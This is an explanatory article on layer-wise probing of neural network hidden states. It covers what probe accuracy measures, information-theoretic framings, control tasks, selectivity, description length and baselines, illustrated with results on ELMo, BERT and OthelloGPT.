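# Layer-wise probing: what accuracy by layer shows about where a property is encoded, and how to compare probe results across models

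## What a probe at one layer measures

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal activations contain. A researcher records the vectors that a trained network produces at some layer, trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict a property of the input from those vectors alone, and treats the probe's accuracy on new examples as evidence of what the vectors contain. The property may be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a sentence or the truth of a statement. Layer-wise probing repeats this at every layer and plots accuracy against depth. Researchers use this curve to argue that a network encodes a property at a particular layer, or that one network encodes it better than another. How well the curve supports these claims depends on what accuracy at a single layer measures, and researchers disagree about that.

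### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors are the input embeddings, or layer 0. The transformer, the dominant architecture in current language models, then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each layer outputs one vector per token position, called the hidden state, activation or representation of that position at that layer.

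A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds something to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the row of hidden states after layer l, and f is the computation inside the next block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, splits f into two parts. First, an attention module computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions for each position and adds it to that position's hidden state. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately and adds its result too. The hidden state therefore equals the input embedding plus everything the attention modules and feed-forward networks have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling between the steps. This running total is called the residual stream.

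What one block adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it, so a probe may find a property many layers after the model last used it. It also matters for probing that only attention moves information between token positions.

### Fitting the probe

To probe for part of speech, for example, a researcher needs a corpus in which annotators have tagged every word. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses 17 coarse tags on English text. The model processes each sentence, and the researcher stores each word's hidden state at the chosen layer. When the tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, Hewitt and colleagues average the vectors of the pieces. The model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change during the experiment.

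The probe is then a function of one stored vector h:

softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row per tag, so Wh + b is a list of 17 scores, which the softmax turns into probabilities that sum to one. With hidden states of 768 numbers, W and b together contain 13,073 adjustable values. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct tag. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out sentences and trains a new W and b for the next layer.

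Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that a probe's accuracy at a given layer depends on the probe, the labelled probing data, the model, and the model's training data.

Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the layer-by-layer linear version, using image recognition networks. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into the ImageNet classes, a probe on the input got 99% of validation images wrong. The error fell at almost every one of the network's 16 blocks and reached 31% at the last. These probes are not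 fully comparable, though, because the later ones had far more input features. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each image channel into a single number, which left 3 numbers at the input and 2,048 in the final blocks.

A probe tests whether information about some factor is present in a given part of a model, but the literature has often drawn broader conclusions from the result. Belinkov describes several of them. A good score is taken to show that the representation is of high quality, that the property is readable or extractable from it, or sometimes even how the model performs its own task. A poor score is taken to show that the property is absent. He observes that papers often use these terms without defining them.

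### Decodable, computed and used

The word "encoded" causes much of the confusion. Consider "love", which is a verb in "they love music" and a noun in "their love of music". At layer 0 the two vectors for "love" are identical, so no probe can do better on this word than to guess its more common tag. Suppose the attention module in layer 3 copies information about the preceding word into the position of "love". From then until layer 20, a linear probe can tell the two uses apart. Only the block at layer 9 uses the distinction, to help predict the next word.

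A probe can decode part of speech in this model at every layer from 3 to 20. Layer 3 computes it, in the sense that it first becomes decodable there. The model uses it in the hidden states of layers 3 to 8, since erasing the distinction at any of those layers would change what layer 9 does. Erasing it at layer 12 would change nothing, even though probe accuracy might well peak there.

Probe accuracy directly measures how well a property can be decoded from a layer's hidden states. A sharp rise in accuracy between neighbouring layers is indirect evidence about where the model computes the property. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the property because, as Belinkov explains, the researcher trains the model and the probe separately, and the model's own predictions play no part in the probe's score. Barez and colleagues add that a hidden state can contain information from earlier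 processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may rely on a correlate of the property, such as word frequency in the case of part of speech. They consider it a misuse of probing to infer that a model relies on a property because a probe finds it, or that a property is missing because a probe fails. Claims about use need experiments that alter the hidden states and observe the effect on the model's output.

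### The data processing inequality

Even the modest claim of decodability meets a difficulty, which comes from information theory. Write H(T) for the entropy of a label T, the uncertainty about it in bits before one has seen anything, and H(T | R) for the uncertainty that remains on average after one has seen a representation R. The difference is the mutual information between them:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

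This is information in Shannon's sense, which assumes an observer with unlimited ability to decode R. If any procedure could recover T from R, however much computation it needed, then R holds full information about T.

The data processing inequality states that computation cannot increase this quantity. Let S be a sentence and R(l) the hidden states at all its positions after layer l. Each layer's states are a function of those before, and therefore

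I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R(1)) ≥ I(T; R(2)) ≥ …

An observer who has the states after layer 1 can run layer 2 on them, and so can work out anything that the states after layer 2 would reveal. A layer's states over the whole sequence therefore contain no more Shannon information about a label than the raw text does.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that a model's layers hold no less information than the input sentence if no two sentences produce the same vectors. This assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, so a collision is very unlikely, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The sentence can then be recovered from its hidden states, so the contextual vectors of BERT, a widely studied language model from 2018, contain exactly as much information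 about syntax as the sentence itself.

A probe for part of speech, however, receives only one position in the sequence, and a single position can gain information. At layer 0 the vector for "love" holds the identity of the word and nothing about its neighbours. Attention adds information about the neighbours, so I(T; R) at that position can rise, at most to the information that the whole sentence carries about the tag. For part of speech the possible rise is small, because most words are not very ambiguous. On English text, Pimentel and colleagues put the entropy of the tags at 3.61 bits. A static vector for the word left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and BERT's contextual vector left 0.23.

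This gain also cannot explain a gradual rise in probe accuracy over many layers. Pimentel and colleagues note that the recovery argument extends to single positions, so one contextual vector is in principle enough to reconstruct the whole sentence. The Shannon information at one position would therefore reach its maximum as soon as attention had combined information from the whole sentence, and stay there. (In a left-to-right model, the maximum depends only on the words up to that position.) Probe accuracy often keeps rising long after that point, as it did for ResNet-50 up to the last block.

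### Usable information

Depth changes how easily a probe of limited capacity can extract information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person who had to recognize the lion quickly could do so only from the photograph.

A layer can make a property readable by a linear probe without adding any Shannon information about it. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, (a, b, 0), where a and b are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, so the state determines the label and holds one full bit of information about it. But neither a nor b is correlated with the label, so the best a linear probe can do by cross-entropy is to assign each answer a probability of one half. Now suppose a feed-forward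 network adds c = max(0, a + b − 1) in the third coordinate, where c is 1 when a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The label then equals a + b − 2c, a linear function of the hidden state, so a linear probe can predict it perfectly.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. One first fixes a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y, for an observer who may use only members of V, is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any of them achieves:

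H_V(Y | R) = the smallest value, over all f in V, of E[−log f[r](y)]

Here f[r](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the correct label y on seeing the representation r. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input and can learn only how common each label is. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

In the calculation above, V is the set of linear probes and H_V(Y) is 1 bit. Before the layer, H_V(Y | R) is also 1 bit, so the usable information is zero. After the layer, H_V(Y | R) is 0, so the usable information is 1 bit. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information, which is 1 bit both before and after the layer.

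The data processing inequality no longer holds when V is restricted, and Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage. Their main example is an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For any realistic reader, the encrypted version contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates that information. Xu and colleagues see the layers of a deep network as similarly making information in raw input usable.

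An ordinary probing experiment already estimates this quantity. Training searches V for the best predictor, and the cross-entropy on held-out data approximates H_V(Y | R). Accuracy is a coarser measure because it depends only on whether the probe ranks the correct label first. Probes at two layers can have the same accuracy even when one is much more confident in its correct answers. The estimate is also tractable, unlike estimates of mutual information in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on its error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples and grows with the richness of V.

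A rise in usable information need not come from training. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a small digit-recognition network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A layer that makes one label easier to read may also make other information harder to recover. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of each layer's input a linear decoder can reconstruct from that layer's output. In seven of nine image networks, including ResNet-50, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly all of it in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters span more than one pixel. The image's class is therefore easiest to read in the output of a layer from which much of the other information is hard to reconstruct.

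### The dispute over what a probe should estimate

Pimentel and colleagues start from the other end. If the question is how much information a representation holds about a property, they argue, then the natural quantity is mutual information, and the choice of probe follows from the mathematics. A probe q is an approximation to the true distribution of labels given the representation. Its cross-entropy H_q(T | R) equals the true uncertainty H(T | R) plus an error term that is never negative. Hence

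I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the strongest probe available. This contradicts the common advice to keep probes simple and the practice of choosing them by selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a task with random labels. Advocates of simple probes worry that a powerful probe might learn the task on its own instead of revealing what the representation encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction because a probe can learn the task from the representation only if the representation contains the necessary information.

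They applied this to multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks of varying depth and size and kept the one that did best on validation data. For part of speech, BERT's estimates were higher than those from fastText, a set of static word vectors, in only five languages, and lower in the other six, by as much as 4.2% of the label entropy in Turkish. For grammatical relations, which depend more on context, BERT's estimates were higher in every language, with the largest gain, 12%, in English.

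By the argument from recoverability, a contextual vector can never hold less information than the word's identity, so the true gains cannot be negative, as some of the measured ones were. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to finite training data, which was not enough for the probe to extract the information that BERT's vectors must contain. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that even a deliberately powerful probe was measuring how learnable the property is from the representation. They largely accept this point. They conclude that probing with perfect probes would teach us about language but not about the representations, and they recommend that future work study ease of extraction, which they leave undefined.

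Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the premise that probing aims to measure mutual information. A function that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary integer would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, yet nobody would call the two equally informative. They therefore take the goal to be usable information, which makes the family V a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property. Choosing linear probes, for example, tests whether the property is stored linearly. On this view, the researcher chooses V for reasons outside the theory and states the choice.

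It is reasonable to start with linear probes because the attention module and the feed-forward network both begin by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, as the equations in Barez and colleagues' survey show. Anything a linear map can pick out is therefore immediately available to the next block. This reason is not conclusive, because both modules then apply nonlinear steps and could use information that no linear probe finds.

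For a curve over layers, Hewitt and colleagues have the stronger position, because a curve of Shannon information would be flat and could be drawn without running the experiment. On their view, though, the statement that layer 8 carries more about part of speech than layer 4 is incomplete without "for linear probes", since another family of probes could in principle reverse it. Belinkov reports that a few studies got higher scores from more complex probes but ranked representations in much the same order, while rankings by selectivity sometimes differed. Spiridonov and colleagues describe the field as still divided between minimal and maximally expressive probes, and they present their own scores as relative to the decoder. They also checked whether the choice of decoder affected their comparison of trained with random weights. In 18 of the 20 cases they examined, whichever of the two preserved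 more under the linear decoder also did so under the widest one.

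## Choosing the probe, the labels and the controls

If a probing result holds only for a stated family of probes, the researcher has to choose that family, the training data, the labels and the baselines before training anything. Each of these choices can change a score by more than one percentage point, and two layers of the same model often differ by less than that.

### Linear or multilayer probes

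A multilayer probe, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, puts one or more hidden layers of nonlinear units between the hidden state and the predicted label. It can read properties that a linear probe misses, such as an exclusive-or of two features, but it can also learn more of the labelling task on its own. ELMo, a language model from 2018, represents each word by 1,024 numbers at each layer. A linear probe that predicts 45 part-of-speech tags from these numbers has about 46,000 parameters, while a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has more than a million. That is enough to memorise the usual tags of many words, which gives good accuracy even if the hidden state contains only the identity of the word.

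Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. A control task for part of speech takes five steps:

1. List every distinct word (word type) in the corpus.
2. For each word type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, using the tag frequencies of the real data.
3. Replace the correct tag of every token with the tag drawn for its word type, whatever the context.
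4. Train a probe of the same kind, with the same settings and the same hidden states, to predict the new tags.
5. Score it on held-out sentences and subtract the result from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the selectivity.

In this task, "love" has the same random tag in "they love music" and "their love of music". The tag doesn't depend on grammar, so the probe must identify the word and memorise its tag. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of held-out tokens whose word occurred in the training data, plus some correct guesses on the rest.

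Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo's first layer with the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text with hand-corrected grammatical annotation. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. The multilayer probe, which had one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra capacity added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The multilayer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Environmental Systems", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper name" in a way the linear probe could not.

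Linear probes are not always sufficient. In dependency edge prediction, the probe must find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, which means it scores each pair of words with a single matrix. Its accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 92.3% for a probe with one hidden layer and 93.9% for a probe with two. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some of ELMo's syntactic information is not available to a bilinear function. But the probe with one hidden layer scored even higher, 93.0%, on the control task, in which each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

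A sensible default is to report the linear probe and run a multilayer one as a check. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for networks trained on formal tasks such as parity. The multilayer probe scored 0.969 where the linear probe scored 0.961, and 0.525 where the linear probe scored 0.560. The restriction to linear probes therefore did not cause the low score.

### Regularisation

Dropout, the most popular way to restrict a multilayer probe, did not work in Hewitt and Liang's tests. It switches off random units during training, and it left the selectivity of the part-of-speech probe almost unchanged, at 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. A penalty on large weights worked best for dependency edges. Stopping training early had little effect on the part-of-speech probe.

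No restriction worked over a broad range of settings, so anyone who uses a multilayer probe has to search for good values and report them. A linear probe was fairly selective without any search. When Hewitt and Liang restricted it by making it compress the hidden state to 10 numbers first, its selectivity rose to 33.0, with 97.0% accuracy on the real task.

### Training-set size and the untrained model

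A probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a list, so a small training set should favour representations in which the property follows a simple rule. Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested this in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* by comparing trained LSTMs with an untrained one, whose weights were random. LSTMs process text one word at a time and were the standard before transformers. The probes had one hidden layer, and their full training set held about 40,000 sentences.

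| Share of probe training data | Untrained network, layer 1 | Bidirectional language model, layer 1 | Most frequent tag of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, training the network appears to add only 3 points of accuracy. With 1% of the data it adds 20, and the probe on the untrained network does worse than a rule that gives every word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that even random layers mix information about neighbouring words into each hidden state, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. They support this by showing that neighbouring words were easier to identify from untrained networks than from any trained one.

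The untrained network also helps interpret a layer profile. The probe scored 93.7% on its first layer and 90.5% on its second, so the architecture alone can make the lower layer score higher. Studies differ in which weights they randomise. Zhang and Bowman randomised all of them, while Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only what came after them. A report should state which weights it randomised.

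A very small training set can also distort the comparison between layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, probed BERT for grammatical relations. Layer 6 gave the best results with all the data, but layer 0 did better with up to 1,024 training examples on one task and up to 512 on another. They suspect that the probe first learns simple cues, such as the word "the", which are clearest in the input embeddings. This does not conflict with Zhang and Bowman's result, because their 1% sample still contained around 9,500 tagged words. Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend plotting accuracy against training-set size, since no single size is clearly right.

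The held-out set must also be large enough for the difference at issue. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, suggest running a small pilot study and then choosing a size that gives at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They compare two probes on the same items with McNemar's test, whose statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of items that only the first probe gets right, and c the number only the second gets right. Suppose two probes differ by 0.6 points on 1,000 items, with b = 30 and c = 24. The statistic is 0.67, far below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. With the same proportions on 40,000 items, it is 26.7, well above the threshold. The test does not measure variation between random seeds, so estimating that requires training each probe several times.

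### Splits and dataset artefacts

When sentences are split randomly into training and test sets, most of the same words appear in both. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) measured the effect of this overlap in 17 common probing datasets. For part of speech in the Penn Treebank, memorising the training labels solved 97.11% of the test items.

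When Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the items that memorisation could solve, about 1,600 of the 56,684 remained. A linear probe's accuracy fell from about 97% to 83% on BERT's top layer, and from about 66% to 25% on a BERT with random weights. They conclude that the small gaps between trained and untrained models in earlier studies came largely from the test sets. The remaining items are mostly rare words and unusual uses, so the 83% is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary text, and it makes sense to report both scores. The problem varies by task, and memorisation solved only 3.35% of the items in a dataset on semantic relations between nouns.

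A stricter split allows no word to occur in both the training and test data. If the examples come from templates, no template should occur in both either, since the probe may otherwise recognise the sentence frame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses short invented stories and leaves whole types of scenario out of the training data. It also trains a classifier on the surface text alone to measure how well the wording predicts the label.

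If a strict split makes all the test words new, no probe can predict their random tags, and control accuracy falls to chance however large the probe is. The same happens when every example gets its own random label, which recent papers also call a control task. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigned a random answer letter to each benchmark question. Nothing a probe learns about such labels carries over to held-out questions, so the resulting "selectivity" is little more than accuracy minus chance and does not measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

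Shuffled labels are still useful for detecting leaks between training and test data and for estimating noise, though estimating noise takes more than one shuffle. *Refit the Probe* used ten, and the average control scores stayed within about 0.2 points of the baseline.

A good control task preserves the shortcut a probe could use and removes every other link between the inputs and the labels. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the shortcut is the word type. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), it is position. The paper's probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a correct answer when the researchers copy it into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real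 labels only among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but removes any link between a label and its individual state, so any amount by which the real probe outscores this control must come from something other than position.

### Defining the label

A linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. The best-known case is OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello from the moves so far. It never received the board as input. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the model and probed it for whether each of the 64 tiles was black, white or empty. Multilayer probes recovered the board well and linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

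In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same model but relabelled each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. With the colour labels, linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy at any layer, while multilayer probes reached 98.7%. With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6%. Always guessing the most common state of each tile gave 61.8%.

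The difference arises because the players alternate turns. A tile is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe cannot compute even if both are linearly readable. Nearly half the tiles are empty on average over a game. A probe that detected those and guessed the colour of the others would score about 73%, which is consistent with the figure of 75%.

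*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same accuracies for the new labels, rising from 90.8% to 99.5% over the layers. It also explains why this result could be expected. The rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Where possible, labels should follow the distinctions that matter for the model's training task. A researcher who tries several definitions should choose among them on one set of data and report the score on another, because the highest of several scores will overstate the probe's accuracy.

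Label frequency also affects what a probe's accuracy shows. In one widely used dataset on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that 78.33% of the test pairs have the answer "no". A probe can reach 78% accuracy on this dataset by always answering "no", so that score is not evidence that the model encodes coreference. Every probe result should be reported with the accuracy obtained by always giving the most common answer.

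### The ELMo reversal

Several early studies found that part of speech was easier to predict from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. These are their results for linear probes, with control accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

| Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
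| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than layer 2's, but layer 2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher. Probes with one hidden layer gave the same two rankings. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1 and, because it is a strong clue to part of speech, may explain that layer's small lead in accuracy. They also observe that layer 2 is barely more accurate than the untrained layer but far more selective.

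Which layer is better depends on the question. Accuracy measures how well a linear probe can tag words from that layer, while selectivity measures how far that accuracy exceeds the same probe's accuracy on arbitrary labels. Layer 2 is less accurate than layer 1 on the real task, so its higher selectivity comes entirely from the control task, where its accuracy is 6.0 points lower. A layer that lost information about word identity and kept everything else would gain selectivity without making part of speech any easier to predict. The reversal also depends on the property. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective at layer 1 (6.7) than at layer 2 (6.2).

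Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object to the reasoning behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task, which implies that control accuracy should not depend on the representation the probe receives. Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. With random weights, control accuracy fell from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear probe and from 69.58% to 45.71% for a multilayer probe.

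ELMo shows the opposite pattern, with higher control accuracy on the untrained layer than on either trained one. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept the trained word vectors, which the random copy of GPT-2 lacked. In both cases, control accuracy depends on how clearly the hidden states show word identity as well as on how much the probe can memorise.

Li and colleagues also found that selectivity and the untrained baseline can lead to opposite judgments of a method. Instead of a probe, they trained a short sequence of vectors to put before the input so that the frozen model itself would output the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three they compared, at 19.80 against 40.81 for the linear probe. But it scored only 13.14% on the random copy of GPT-2, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.84%. Selectivity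 is therefore most useful for choosing between ordinary probes on the same layer. Comparisons between layers are clearer when real and control accuracy are reported separately, rather than only as a difference.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's results suggest a weaker reading of high selectivity than that of Barez and colleagues, who still present it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its hidden state in BERT. The probes identified the next word correctly in 62.3% of cases at layer 3 and the previous word in 51.2% at layer 2, against 12% or less at layer 0. A probe might therefore predict a word's part of speech from the surrounding words. The control task cannot detect this, because its labels don't depend on context.

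### Description length

A probe's final accuracy does not show how much effort the probe needed to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

In the version they call the online code, sender and receiver agree in advance on the type of probe, the random seed and the training procedure. The sender transmits the first t(1) labels with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on these examples. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, in which a label that the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until all n labels have arrived. The total is

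L = t(1) log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t(i)+1 to t(i+1) | their hidden states)

The sum runs over the blocks after the first, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t(i) examples. Voita and Titov end the blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data, so they train ten probes per layer. The Penn Treebank training set has 950,028 words and 45 tags, so the first block takes about 950 words × 5.49 bits per word, or 5,200 bits. A uniform code for the whole set would take 5.2 million bits. The compression is the length of this uniform code divided by L.

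A representation gets a short code if the probe predicts well after few examples. The online code thus adds up performance over the whole learning curve, and the researcher need not pick one training-set size. For ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers, it gave these results:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Code length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
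| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This is possible because a word's identity fully determines its random tag, while its real tag can depend on context. The code for the random tags was still much longer, because the probe had to learn them word by word.

On the real task, ELMo's layer 1 has a shorter code than layer 2, so description length ranks the two layers in the same order as accuracy and in the opposite order to selectivity. Subtracting the real code length from the control code length would put layer 2 ahead again (602, against 419 for layer 1). The reversal therefore comes from subtracting a control score, whichever measure one uses.

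Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but lower accuracy with another (97.38% against 97.48%). The code lengths of the two layers were well separated for all five seeds. On a different corpus, the trained and untrained versions of layer 1 differed by only 2.1 points in accuracy (97.8% and 95.7%), but the untrained version's code was about 50% longer (294 kilobits against 192).

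Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that description length is needed for large datasets. For a simple probe with p adjustable values and n examples, a standard approximation of the probe's own description length is (p/2) log n, which is the same for any two representations of equal width. After removing the items that memorisation could solve, they also separated trained from untrained models with ordinary probes. However, their formula covers only the description of the probe when n is large. The online code also includes the errors the probe makes after few examples, which can differ greatly between representations. Cleaning the test set takes less work and should come first. Description length is worth the extra training when accuracies are close to the ceiling or change order between seeds. It is harder to use across models because it depends on the width of the hidden states and the amount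 of data.

### Layer 0 as a baseline

The score at layer 0 shows how much a probe can predict from the input alone. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, probes trained on all the data reached 90.2% at layer 0 of the untrained network. More than half of the rise from that score to the trained language model's layer 1 score also appeared in the untrained network. Without the layer 0 and untrained-network baselines, a reader might attribute the whole rise to what the model had learned.

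Leung (2026), in a personal blog post titled *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer language model, averaged over each prompt. The first task was to tell positive from negative adjectives in fixed templates. Accuracy on 48 held-out prompts was 1.000 at layer 0 and stayed there through almost all the layers. None of the held-out sentiment words occurred in the training data, but words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar input embeddings, so the probe could classify new words from their embeddings alone. The accuracy curve therefore cannot show where the model computes sentiment.

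For the second task, Leung combined the adjective with negation, so that "not terrible" counts as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. This is another exclusive-or, so neither the adjective nor the "not" predicts the label alone. Accuracy on 64 held-out prompts rose from 0.500 (chance) at layer 0 to 1.000 by layer 8. On this task, the probe could succeed only if the layers in between had combined the adjective with the negation.

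With 64 prompts, the accuracy of a probe that guesses has a standard error of about 6 points. The scores of 0.59, 0.64 and 0.56 at layers 1 to 3 are therefore hard to tell from chance, but the 0.88 at layer 5 is well above it. Leung's control scores are also noisy. Selectivity on the first task peaked at 0.73, so the probe with shuffled labels scored about 0.27 at that layer, far below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

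## Reading the accuracy curve across layers

Layer-by-layer accuracy curves take a few common shapes. *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) reports that accuracy on higher-level linguistic tasks commonly rises steeply in the first layers, then flattens out, and often drops again in the last ones. Other curves start near their maximum, or stay near chance for a third of the network. Each shape has more than one possible cause, and different causes imply different things about where the model encodes the property.

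### High accuracy from layer 0

If accuracy is already high at layer 0, the input embeddings predict most of the labels. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), a probe on layer 0 of BERT-large got 89% of part-of-speech tags right, so the 24 layers above could add at most 11 percentage points.

Probe accuracy can also be well above chance at every layer even when training has contributed nothing detectable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared BERT-base with copies that had new random weights. Linear probes for film-review sentiment, applied to the averaged hidden states, beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random copies at any layer. For part of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The paper warns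 against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, because much of it is linearly readable from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The residual stream helps explain why the information survives, since a random block adds its output to the embedding instead of replacing it.

To find out which layer computes such a property, a researcher can choose labels that a probe on layer 0 cannot predict, as Leung did with negated adjectives, or measure only what each layer adds to layer 0.

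### A rise followed by a plateau

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) gives an example from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Yan prompted the model to add two numbers and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the sum from the hidden state of the last input token. Accuracy stayed near the baseline up to layer 8, then climbed slowly, rose sharply around layer 16, and was close to 100% from layer 19 onwards.

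The plateau does not show that the layers after 19 keep working on the sum. The residual stream carries earlier results forward, so the curve would look the same if those layers ignored the sum. One way to separate new information from old is to probe what a module adds to the stream instead of the stream itself. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, did this for a word's lemma, its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). In the middle layers, lemmas became much harder to read from the attention modules' outputs but stayed more accessible in the residual stream. This is consistent with the stream carrying lemma information forward from earlier layers. The evidence is limited, though, because they averaged over the attention heads (the parallel parts of each module) and did not report the feed-forward networks separately.

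A plateau can also hide changes. Because the researcher trains a new probe at every layer, accuracy stays high even if later layers encode the property along a different direction in the hidden state. Applying the layer 19 probe unchanged to layer 25 would reveal this change. Cross-entropy may also keep improving from layer to layer after accuracy levels off.

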